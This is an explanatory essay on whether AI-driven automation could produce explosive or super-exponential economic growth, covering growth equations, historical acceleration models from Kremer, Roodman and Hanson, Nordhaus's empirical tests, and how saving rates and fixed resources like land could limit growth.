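# Could AI-driven automation produce super-exponential economic growth, and what could slow growth instead?

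## Growth rates, and the parts of a growth model

Economic growth is the rise in the quantity of goods and services people produce. In the United States it has been roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Artificial intelligence (AI) has led some economists and AI researchers to doubt that growth will stay this steady. If machines could do the work of people, including the research that leads to better machines, then higher output would fund more machines, which would bring more output and more discoveries, and the growth rate itself might keep rising. Others expect growth to stay near its present pace for decades, or to fall, because some tasks, inputs and institutions will change slowly. Much of the dispute is about the values of a few numbers in a small family of equations.

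### Doubling times

Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. At 10% a year it doubles in a little over 7 years, and at 30% in about 2 years and 8 months. Over 25 years, compounding makes an economy 1.6 times as large at 2% growth, about 11 times as large at 10%, and about 700 times as large at 30%.

Growth at any constant percentage rate, even 30%, is *exponential*, and each doubling takes the same time. Growth is *super-exponential* when the percentage rate keeps rising, so that doublings take ever less time. For example, an economy that starts at 2% growth would grow super-exponentially if its growth rate rose in proportion to its output, doubling whenever output doubled.

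| Output compared with the start | Years needed at a constant 2% | Years needed if the rate doubles with output | Growth rate reached on the accelerating path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 35 | 25 | 4% |
| 4 times | 70 | 37.5 | 8% |
| 8 times | 105 | 44 | 16% |
| 16 times | 140 | 47 | 32% |
| 32 times | 175 | 48 | 64% |

On the accelerating path, the first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. These times add up to 50 years (25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + …), so if the path is taken literally, output would become infinite in year 50.

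### One equation, three kinds of growth

A single equation covers both columns of years:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is whatever is growing, such as output or the level of technology. The left side, dA/dt, is the amount added to A per unit of time, k is a positive constant that sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent. This exponent is an elasticity, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. If A rises by 1%, the amount added each year rises by about p%.

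When p is below one, the additions to A grow more slowly than A, so the percentage growth rate falls. Growth can still continue. With p = ½, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), A grows with the square of time, which is faster than a straight line and slower than any exponential. When p equals one, growth is exponential. When p is above one, the growth rate rises as A rises, and A follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The accelerating path in the table has p = 2.

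That date is a *finite-time singularity*. It is 1/((p − 1)·g) years away, where g is the initial growth rate. If g = 2%, that is 50 years for p = 2 and 500 years for p = 1.1. So a growth exponent p above one does not by itself mean the singularity is near.

A singularity in a model means that, over some range, a higher level brings a higher growth rate, and that some force missing from the equation must take over before the date of the singularity. It is not a forecast that something will become infinite. Ord, writing about the capability of AI systems, is not sure that anyone in the field believes that; researchers typically expect the model to stop matching reality at some earlier point. Ordinary exponentials also stop fitting eventually. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they run short of food or room, but the exponential still describes the first few hours well. The singularity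 does not show when the model will stop fitting, which could be after A has grown a millionfold or after it has doubled once.

This refutes one common objection, that a model in which output becomes infinite must be worthless. It does not show that any real economy would stay on such a curve for long. The exponent can also change along the way. Cunningham and colleagues stress that a process may sustain its own acceleration for a time and then lose that ability when some input runs short.

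Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching a singularity. In Ord's example, dA/dt = kA·log(A), the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A. It eventually exceeds any fixed level, but A stays finite at every date. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but are finite at any moment, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time.

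### Output and what goes into it

None of this explains why p should take one value or another. For that, economists start from a production function, an equation that links an economy's output to its inputs. The usual one is

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is a year's output, measured as gross domestic product for a country or gross world product for the world. K is capital, such as machines, buildings and computers, and L is labour. A is *total factor productivity* (TFP), or how much output an economy gets from given amounts of capital and labour. It reflects technology, know-how and anything else that lets the same people produce more with the same machines. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital. In competitive markets, 1 − α equals the labour share, the fraction of income paid to workers. That share is about 60% in rich countries, so α is about 0.4.

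Doubling both capital and labour exactly doubles output. This property is called *constant returns to scale*, and the intuition is that a second factory with the same equipment and an equally good crew will produce as much as the first. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 32%. Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that if you add machines without adding workers, eventually all the workers are busy with the machines they already run.

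Because of these diminishing returns, investment alone cannot sustain growth. Each further round of machines yields less extra output to reinvest, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines rises with the total number of machines, so output eventually levels off. In the long run, TFP growth keeps output per worker rising. With α at 0.4, TFP growth of 1.2% a year is enough for 2% growth in output per worker, because part of the extra output goes into new capital.

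TFP differs from the other inputs because any number of factories can use the same design, while a machine can be in only one factory at a time. Economists call ideas *nonrival* for this reason. A firm can build a second factory without reinventing its products, so doubling capital and labour is enough to double output. Doubling A as well quadruples it. The economy therefore has *increasing returns to scale* when ideas are counted among the inputs.

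Whether increasing returns lead to accelerating growth depends on which inputs are *accumulable*, meaning that people can use higher output to get more of them. Capital is accumulable because a richer country can buy more machines. Technology is accumulable in part, since output pays for laboratories and researchers. Labour is not, at least today, because higher output does not give a country more people. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains that the scarcer of capital and labour then holds output back.

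A rough test is to double only the accumulable inputs, meaning those that output can buy, and see what happens to output. If output less than doubles, the feedback between output and inputs weakens with each round, and growth fades unless something outside the loop sustains it. If output exactly doubles, growth can be exponential, and if it more than doubles, growth can accelerate. AI differs from other useful machines in these models if it can replace workers, because labour, the largest input in the economy, then becomes something that output can buy.

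### Where new ideas come from

The test is only rough because people cannot buy technology the way they buy machines, at a steady price per unit. They have to discover it, and discoveries may get harder. The standard equation for this goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

The left side is the flow of new ideas, measured by how much they add to technology. R is research effort, for instance the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ, usually at most one, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is ½, doubling the number of researchers working at once produces only 41% more new ideas, because some of them work toward the same result. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When β is above zero, the same research effort improves technology by a smaller percentage as technology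 advances.

Jones was responding to evidence from the industrial countries, which did not support the prediction of many earlier models that more research effort would permanently raise the growth rate. In his version, a constant number of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth, because with R fixed the equation reduces to dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 − β is less than one. Steady growth then requires steadily growing research effort, and ultimately a growing population. This approach is called *semi-endogenous growth theory* because research inside the model generates growth, while population growth, which comes from outside the model, sets the long-run rate.

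The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, provided that effort grows steadily. In the long run, technology grows r times as fast as research effort. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for the whole economy, though estimates for individual fields vary widely. At one third, each doubling of technology takes eight times as much research effort as the one before.

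If AI systems do the research, and better technology increases their effective number proportionally, then R rises in proportion to A and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. This exponent exceeds one exactly when λ exceeds β, that is, when r is above one. Much of the argument about self-accelerating AI research is about whether r is above one and whether R would really rise in proportion to A.

Trammell and Korinek observe that an estimate of the ratio r cannot distinguish a world where λ and β are both low from one where both are high. Two economists could therefore agree on r but expect very different growth over the coming decades. If research effort suddenly rose tenfold with λ = 1 and β = 3, technology would at first advance ten times as fast, but the gain would fade quickly as ideas became harder to find. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3, r would still be one third, but the initial speed-up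 would be only 26%.

### Tasks, and how far one can stand in for another

The production function treats all labour as a single input, so it can't easily represent a technology that automates some jobs but not others. A *task model* divides production into many tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Automation then means that machines take over a task that people used to do.

How much this helps depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, cost-minimizing firms reduce their use of it relative to the other by σ%. Take a laundry that washes and irons shirts. If nothing can replace ironing, σ is zero, and a faster washing machine doesn't help once unironed shirts are piling up. If the new machine leaves fewer creases, better washing saves some ironing,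 and σ is above zero. If customers are happy to wear creased shirts, σ is high and the ironing hardly matters.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) combine the tasks with a formula that is standard in this literature:

Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y_i is the amount of task i done, and Σ means the sum over all tasks. Suppose the laundry has just these two tasks, does equal amounts of each, and then does ten times as much washing. With σ = ½, output rises by 82%, and no amount of washing could more than double it. With σ = 2, output more than quadruples and has no ceiling. The boundary between these cases is σ = 1, where output slightly more than triples and the formula, with suitable weights on the tasks, takes the same multiplicative form as K^α·L^(1−α).

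When the elasticity of substitution is below one, the scarcest task limits total output. An essential task whose slow progress limits output is called a *weak link*. Jones points out that a desktop computer holds 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute.

Substitution can occur within a task or between tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can completely replace a person within a task, but one task is a poor replacement for another. Even if AI can substitute for labour in every task it has reached, that may be a poor guide to total output if people must do the rest.

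### What "explosive" means

Researchers define "explosive" growth differently. Davidson uses the term for gross world product growing by more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use nearly the same threshold but require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), which Davidson wrote with Halperin and colleagues, applies the word to super-exponential growth at any speed. From here on, *explosive growth* means world output growing by 30% a year or more, and *super-exponential growth* means that the growth rate itself is rising.

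Growth can be explosive without being super-exponential, and the reverse is also possible. If growth jumped to 30% a year and stayed there, it would be explosive but only exponential. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, US growth accelerates for at least the next 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.

So there are three separate questions: whether AI would make growth faster, whether growth would then keep accelerating, and how soon anyone could tell. A move from 2% growth to a steady 5% would be a historic change, cutting the doubling time from 35 years to 14, but it would not involve runaway feedback. For growth to keep accelerating, the growth exponent must rise above one and stay there. The timing depends on the exponent, the starting rate and delays. After ten years, the accelerating economy in the table, which reaches infinity in year 50, is 25% larger than at the start,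 while the economy with constant 2% growth is 22% larger. An ordinary recession would be enough to hide that difference.

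## The long acceleration of growth, and why it stopped

By the usual estimates, the world economy's growth accelerated over most of the past ten thousand years, although a single decade is too short to distinguish accelerating growth from steady growth. Davidson reports that annual growth of world output first passed 0.03% around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first of those tenfold rises took more than six thousand years, and the second took about five hundred. Another tenfold rise, to 30% a year, would bring explosive growth, and simply extrapolating the sequence would put it within a few decades. Whether that extrapolation is informative depends on why growth accelerated and whether the cause still operates.

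### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) gave an explanation that needs only two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that when people learn to grow more food, population rises until income per person falls back to the level where births match deaths. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something everyone can use, so doubling the population doubles the percentage rate at which technology improves.

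Let N be the population and A the level of technology. Suppose that land, which is fixed, has a one-third share in output, a figure Kremer considers generous. Output is then proportional to A·N^(2/3), and income per person to A/N^(1/3). If income per person always returns to the same level, N must rise with the cube of A, so population grows three times as fast as technology. Technology grows at the rate gN, where g is each person's research productivity. The growth rate of population is therefore 3gN, which means that

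dN/dt = 3g·N²

This is dA/dt = kA^p again, with population in place of A and a growth exponent of two.

The data roughly follow this pattern. World population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then until the year 1, by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600, and by about 2% in the 1960s. In Kremer's main regression, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth.

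A correlation between two rising series is weak evidence that one causes the other, so Kremer also looked for a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If more people mean more ideas, the larger regions should have developed technology faster. By 1500, the five regions' technology ranked exactly by land area, an order that had a 1 in 120 chance of arising at random. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars, mainland Australians hunted and gathered, Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before.

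But the regions differed in more than size. Davidson notes that Eurasia may have started with better plants and animals to domesticate. The magnitudes don't match either. Kremer's equation reproduces the Old World's population density in 1500 only if each billion people adds more than three percentage points to growth, about six times the regression's figure. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that size helped, but poor evidence that the exponent is two.

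### A singularity in 2047

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date Kremer presumes they meant as a joke. Population growth instead peaked in the 1960s and has slowed since.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the idea to world output and gave it a proper statistical footing. In simplified form, the model is

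growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is gross world product, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ is a constant that covers depreciation. B is the scale effect, and the growth exponent is 1 + B. Using data from 10,000 BC onward, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, doubling output raises the growth rate by nearly half if depreciation is ignored.

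Random shocks matter more in Roodman's model than in earlier work, which usually fitted a smooth curve to the data and treated each departure from it as an error with no later effects. In Roodman's model, a shock changes the size of the economy, which affects all subsequent growth. If an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, everything that depends on the wheel comes later too. The gap between lucky and unlucky histories widens over time, so the model gives a probability distribution over future output instead of a single path.

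Even with randomness in the model, the preferred fit gives about a 1 in 10^69 chance of never reaching a singularity, and the median date for reaching one is 2047. Davidson reports that the same model puts the first year of explosive growth at 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. These probabilities hold only if the equation is right, and Roodman's own tests suggest that it leaves out something important. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was progressively higher within the model's predicted range, and since 1960 it has been progressively lower. Independent shocks should not produce this pattern. When Roodman fitted the equation to output per person instead of total output, the median simulated history exploded before 6600 BC.

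### Bad data, and the case for a single break

Roodman's early figures for world output are estimates, since nobody recorded it at the time. He takes early population from the same reference work as Kremer, sets income at $400 per person in 10,000 BC, and fills the gaps between later estimates by assuming that income rose in step with population. As a result, average income in the series falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death left surviving Europeans richer. To test how much such errors matter, Roodman scaled the early figures up or down, by a factor of almost three for the oldest, and the median date moved only between 2043 and 2050. This test covers early figures that are all too high or all too low, but not figures whose pattern over time is wrong.

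*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) questions this pattern. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what appears to be one speculative paragraph in a decades-old book. He also examined archaeological datasets that economists had not used, and found that the best-grounded ones are slightly hard to reconcile with a growth rate that rises in proportion to the size of the economy. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel sees almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and thinks a one-off transition fits the data at least as well.

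The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) had already formalised a history of separate eras. It models world output as a combination of exponential modes, each with its own constant growth rate. A faster mode starts tiny and eventually overtakes the slower one. The figures here are from a May 2000 revision.

| Era | Begins to dominate | Doubling time of output |
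|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years |

Hanson's model dates the transition to industry so late because it lets farming and industry blend slowly. It still implies growth of 5% to 6% a year in 2020, the midpoint of that transition. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of less than 4% a year. The slow growth of recent decades is therefore a problem for Hanson's model as well as for Roodman's curve.

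If the next era outpaced the industrial era by as much as earlier eras outpaced their predecessors, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The final version of Hanson (2000) gives the doubling time in days. This estimate is extrapolated from three ratios, one of which compares human hunters with the evolution of animal brains, so I would use it only to show that the pattern of past eras does not rule out another jump in growth.

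Garfinkel's critics accept much of what he says about the data. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied under the post that discarding the doubtful figures for the years 1 to 1500 removes only some of the evidence for continuous acceleration. After 1500, where the figures are better, growth rose over several centuries, a pattern that three pure exponentials fit badly. Roodman separately objected that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B equals one, although any B above zero produces a singularity. He also conceded that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and that the episodes may all be over.

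A slow, single break between 1500 and 1900 would produce much the same figures as a continuous law, so we cannot tell from the data which is right. The choice affects what we can infer about AI from history, because a continuous law implies a date for explosive growth, whereas one or two breaks show only that growth rates can change a great deal. Davidson adds that anyone who expects no further break must explain why the earlier ones happened and why they have stopped.

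### How richer parents broke the loop

Davidson's own explanation starts from Kremer's loop, in which more ideas brought more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in the industrial countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, a change called the *demographic transition*. Extra output now made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Kremer had built this into the fuller version of his model, where technology eventually improves faster than population can keep up, incomes rise, and fertility falls.

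The equations from the previous section show why one broken link matters so much. Suppose capital, research effort and any other accumulable inputs rise in proportion to output, while inputs with a combined share f of income stay fixed. Output then rises with technology as A^(1/f). Putting this into the equation for new ideas gives a growth exponent of 1 + λ/f − β, which is above one when the returns to research, r, exceed f.

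In a farming economy whose population grows with output, only land and other natural resources are fixed. Roodman gives them a 10% share in an illustrative model, so growth accelerates if r exceeds one tenth. From US data for 1930 to 2015, he derives an r of about one quarter, which is enough. Once population stops responding to output, labour also becomes a fixed input, and the fixed share f rises to at least 0.6. Growth then stops accelerating, because r is too small whether it is one quarter or the one third that Trammell and Korinek cite.

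If AI systems could replace people in both production and research, output could buy more labour again and f would fall. More ideas would raise output, more output would buy more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas. Davidson expects by default that this loop would restart the super-exponential growth that the old one produced.

The timing is consistent with falling fertility having weakened the loop. The growth rate of income per person in the leading economies stopped rising around 1900, soon after their fertility began to fall. Worldwide, births per woman halved from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s, the same decades in which output fell behind Roodman's curve. But growth would also have leveled off after a single industrial break, even if fertility had not fallen. The plateau is therefore weak evidence that the loop drove the earlier acceleration,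 and the claim that AI would restart the loop rests more on the theory of nonrival ideas than on the historical record.

### Two percent through electricity and the internet

Sceptics give the most weight to the plateau in growth rates. Since 1870 Americans have electrified their homes and factories and adopted computers and the internet, while income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, with the Great Depression the only large departure. If none of those technologies raised the growth rate, AI may not either. It could be one more invention that the economy needs just to stay on trend, because growth would have slowed without new technologies of that size.

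This is a good reason to expect the next few years to resemble the last few, and Davidson gives the recent record more weight than the ancient one over short horizons. That record is less informative about machines that could do nearly all work. Electric motors and computers took over many tasks, but factories and offices still needed people, so labour remained the scarce input. Because f stayed high throughout, we can't learn from the record what would happen if it fell. Growth has also been less steady in England and in Western Europe as a whole than in the United States.

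Steady growth is hard to explain. It requires a growth exponent of exactly one, and in most models even a slight change in some parameter turns it into acceleration or decline. Roodman argues that the standard models produce constant growth only when economists assume it. Jones's semi-endogenous theory explains steady growth by proposing that a steadily growing number of researchers can offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains modern steady growth in this way.

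Roodman objects that growth in US income per person did not fall as population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. The theory can still explain this, because growth depends on the number of researchers, which kept growing exponentially as a larger share of people went into research, though that share cannot rise forever.

### Growth without enough new researchers

If AI does not replace researchers, the same theory predicts a slowdown. Even in the United Nations' high projection, world population growth falls from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. With r at one third, research effort must grow three times as fast as TFP. Sustaining today's 2% growth in output per worker therefore requires research effort to grow by about 3.6% a year. If growth in research effort fell to 1%, TFP growth would settle at a third of a percent, and growth in output per worker at a little under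 0.6%.

How soon this would show depends on λ and β separately. If research effort stopped growing today, TFP growth would halve in about 28 years with λ = 1 and β = 3, but in about 280 years with λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3.

A shrinking population is worse for growth. In Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), living standards level off as the population dwindles. If research effort falls by a constant percentage each year, the total effort over all future years is finite, so the equation for new ideas puts a ceiling on technology. With λ = 1, β = 3 and research effort falling 1% a year, technology would level off about two thirds above its present level.

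## What happens when machines can replace all labour

A shortage of people causes this slowdown, and machines that could do all human work would end the shortage. The economy could then expand by building more machines, much as farming societies once expanded by raising more children. The argument assumes that machines can do every task and build more machines without human help, that people reinvest enough of the output, and that no input in fixed supply, such as land, limits growth.

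### From diminishing returns to Y = AK

An economy's stock of capital grows each year by what people save and shrinks by what wears out:

dK/dt = sY − δK

Here s is the fraction of output that people save and invest, and δ now stands for depreciation, the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, s·(Y/K) − δ. As long as people do the work, diminishing returns reduce this rate to zero unless technology improves or the workforce grows. With 25% saving and 5% depreciation, growth stops when capital is worth five years of output.

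Now suppose that firms can build machine workers. Doubling K can then double both the equipment and the workforce that runs it, so with constant returns to scale output doubles too. Once machine workers vastly outnumber people, output per unit of capital is a constant, A:

Y = AK

growth rate = sA − δ

This is the earlier production function with an exponent of one on capital instead of 0.4. The variable A still measures productivity, but it now also depends on how cheaply firms can build machine workers.

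If an economy's capital is worth three years of output, A is one third. With 5% depreciation and a saving rate of 25%, the economy grows by 25%/3 − 5%, or about 3% a year. If people saved everything and consumed nothing, it would grow by about 28% a year. That upper limit is the economy's *self-reproduction rate*, the fastest its machines and buildings could multiply.

| Capital, in years of output | Growth if people save 25% | Growth if they save 50% | Growth if they save everything |
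|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | none | 1.7% | 8% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 11.7% | 28% |
| 1 | 20% | 45% | 95% |

So full automation does not guarantee fast growth. At ordinary saving rates, the economy in the middle row would grow no faster than many countries do now, though it could keep growing without better technology.

The middle row isn't guaranteed either. Trammell and Korinek give a version of the model in which firms start building machine workers as soon as it is profitable. Suppose this happens when capital is worth three years of output and its exponent is 0.4. One more unit of capital then adds only 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.13 units of output a year, and every later unit adds the same. As machines come to outnumber people, A approaches 0.13, which is the top row of the table. To reach the middle row, the cost of machine workers must fall to little more than a fifth of the price at which firms first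 found them worth building. But automation can begin without machine workers getting cheaper. If machines that can do all work can be built at some price, however high, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying.

If A is fixed, growth is exponential even with full automation. Growth keeps accelerating only if A also rises, so that machines can produce copies of themselves in less and less time. If A started at one third and rose 1% a year, with a saving rate of 25%, growth would climb from 3.3% to 11.7% in about 70 years and become explosive in a little over 140. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" explosion, in which growth keeps accelerating but output does not become infinite in finite time.

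In another of Trammell and Korinek's cases, capital can reproduce without human help, but making consumer goods still takes labour. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in consumer goods is one, consumption grows at α times the rate of capital, and workers keep a constant share of income from those goods. If the elasticity is below one, the shortage of labour holds consumption back however fast capital grows.

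### Hanson's tenfold jump

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) presents an early model in which output grows 4.3% a year before machines can replace people and 45% a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months. The model assumes that population grows 1.5% a year, general technology improves 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. In its production function, labour has an exponent of 0.25, ordinary computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. To be conservative, Hanson assumed that doubling every input would less than double output, which rules out accelerating growth in the basic model.

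Most of this jump comes from assuming that machine workers get cheaper as fast as computers. In Hanson's formula, if their price halves every ten years instead of every two, growth after automation is about 12.5%. If the price stays constant, growth is 4.3%, the same as before automation. Machines that do physical work also need motors and metal, but the model assumes their whole price falls as fast as a computer's. The 45% growth figure is therefore better evidence about an economy of office work than about one that also includes physical work, such as building houses.

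Hanson also tried a version of the model in which technology improves with production experience. In this version, lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth is no longer possible. The model is too sensitive to its inputs to be useful for forecasting, since it goes from normal to runaway growth when machines take over a twenty-fifth of labour's role. It does show that the result depends strongly on whether technology responds to output.

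### Nordhaus's six tests

The economist William Nordhaus asked whether any of this was visible in US data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He used "singularity" to mean the moment when growth passes 20% a year, not the finite-time singularity defined earlier. The figures here are from that 2017 draft, and he published the final version in 2021.

In Nordhaus's model, growth accelerates even if machines are imperfect substitutes for people, as long as the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour stays above one and capital keeps improving. Capital's share of income then rises toward 100% and the economy approaches Y = AK. Because A keeps rising, so does the growth rate. In one simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers is constant, and each unit of capital does 10% more work every year. Growth seems to change little for decades because labour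 still has a large share of income, but after about 70 years it is extremely high.

An economy on this path should show several signs before growth takes off, and Nordhaus looked for six.

| Sign | US evidence up to about 2015 |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous, with estimates close to one |
| Rising productivity growth | No: TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year in 2000–2014 |
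| Rising capital share of income | Yes: up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information technology rising as a share of capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Fast productivity growth in industries that use information technology | No |

The last test allows for the possibility that official statistics missed improvements in computers and software. Any such improvements should still have raised measured productivity in the industries that bought these products.

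In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income passes 80%. If the share kept rising as it had since 2000, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Extrapolating the rise in information technology's share of capital gave an even later date. Both dates assume the shares keep rising at their past pace, so they are a poor guide if a new kind of machine suddenly becomes able to do most jobs. The tests are better at detecting whether capital has begun to replace labour across the economy than at predicting when it will.

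Trammell and Korinek mention that extending Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 leaves its conclusions unchanged. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) is a fuller update that keeps three of Nordhaus's six tests and adds others. Among the tests it dropped is the ratio of capital to output, because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. In a Y = AK economy where A is rising, each machine produces more over time, so the ratio eventually falls.

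As of July 2026, the lab rated the evidence for a transformation as strong on two of 12 indicators, mild on four and neutral on six. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of business capital made up of software and research. The lab compares recent values with a range centred on the indicator's 2010 level, so an indicator can be rated strong just because an existing trend has continued since then, as it has for both of these. Growth in output and productivity is close to normal.

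One neutral indicator of whether machines are starting to build machines is the share of electronics spending that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, which the lab traces through the whole supply chain. If capital received all of it, machines would be making electronics with no paid human labour at any stage. Capital's share is flat or slightly falling.

### Why production matters more than research alone

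Trammell and Korinek, in the final version of their review (2026), find that automating production has a more robust effect on growth than automating research, the focus of much discussion of AI and growth. If AI systems replace all researchers but factories and offices still need people, research effort grows with the capital stock instead of the population, so better technology leads to more research. But this loop fades unless the returns to research, r, are at least one. If r is one third, automating research raises long-run growth in technology only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

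The temporary effect could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. They also estimate that this capacity doubles about every ten months. A burst of research on that scale might produce the machines that automate everything else. Adding AI researchers may also yield more than adding human ones, because a laboratory can copy its best system instead of hiring less able people.

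Other theories suggest less growth. If experiments must be done in sequence, adding researchers soon stops helping. Firms may also invest less in new products if they expect faster research to let rivals overtake them sooner. Either effect could limit how fast technology advances, however many AI researchers there are.

Automating production avoids most of these disputes, because machines can multiply even if technology (A) stands still. Any improvement in A then makes them multiply faster, and even a fixed number of human researchers would keep A rising, though ever more slowly. If machines also did the research, and natural resources imposed no limit, any value of r above zero would lead to a finite-time singularity in the semi-endogenous model. This result is more robust but requires more of the machines, which would have to mine, build and repair things as well as think.

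### If displaced workers stop saving

In the Y = AK example, people must invest 15% of output just to replace worn-out machines. Full automation moves nearly all income from workers to the owners of machines, so growth depends on how much those owners save.

In two hypothetical economies, workers earn 60% of income and total saving is 22% of income. In the first, workers save 10% of their earnings and owners save 40%. Once owners receive all the income, saving rises to 40%, and with capital worth three years of output, the economy grows about 8% a year. In the second, workers save 30% and the owners, who are mostly retired, save 10%. The same shift in income lowers saving to 10%, which is too little to replace the machines that wear out, so the capital stock shrinks.

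Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save a smaller fraction of their income, so present saving habits look more like those of the first economy. The second economy resembles models by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff in 2012 and by Sachs, Seth Benzell and Guillermo LaGarda in 2015, in which retired people who place little weight on the future hold most of the capital. Robots lower young people's wages, so the young save less, and the old spend their gains. In the 2015 model, as Nordhaus describes it, robots are more likely to leave young workers and later generations worse off when the saving rate is low.

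*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines *breakaway* as the point at which automation can pay for its own expansion without workers' savings. This happens when the saving from the income of ordinary capital and machine workers exceeds the investment needed to maintain the machines and keep extending automation to new tasks. An economy could automate nearly every task without reaching breakaway, or reach it while people still do many tasks.

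Each further step of automation affects this surplus by changing total output and by moving income from workers to the owners of machines, who save part of it. In the model, a step lowers output when machine workers are still scarce or unproductive compared with people, but the shift in income can be large enough to sustain automation anyway. The model fixes the saving rate for each type of income, so it leaves out the possibility that owners save more as returns improve.

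Trammell and Korinek prove that an investor with stable preferences would not cut saving fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. In a Y = AK economy the return on investment is A, so the reward for postponing consumption rises as A does. The exception is an investor whose willingness to postpone consumption falls quickly enough as wealth grows. The proof applies to someone who continues to weigh the present against the future, which the retired owners in the Sachs models have little reason to do. Whether saving would be sufficient therefore depends on who owns the machines and on whether firms or governments reinvest what households spend.

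Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, are more optimistic. They expect physical capital, such as compute and robots, to be the slowest-growing essential input after full automation, and its scarcity to make households save enough to keep output growing. They assume this saving response rather than derive it from a model of household behaviour.

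### What a fixed input does

Machines cannot make more land. Let W be the fixed amount of land, standing for all natural resources, and f its share of income:

Y = A·K^(1−f)·W^f

The diminishing returns have come back, with land in the place of labour. As in the farming economy, output in the long run rises with technology as A^(1/f). If TFP grows at the rate g_A, output therefore grows at the rate

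g = g_A/f

Fixed land therefore makes growth exponential rather than accelerating when TFP rises at a constant rate, though growth can still be very fast. With labour fixed and a capital share of one third, TFP growth of 1% a year raises output by 1.5% a year. If land is the only fixed input and has a 5% share, the same TFP growth raises output by 20% a year. With the 10% land share in Roodman's illustrative model, output grows by 10% a year.

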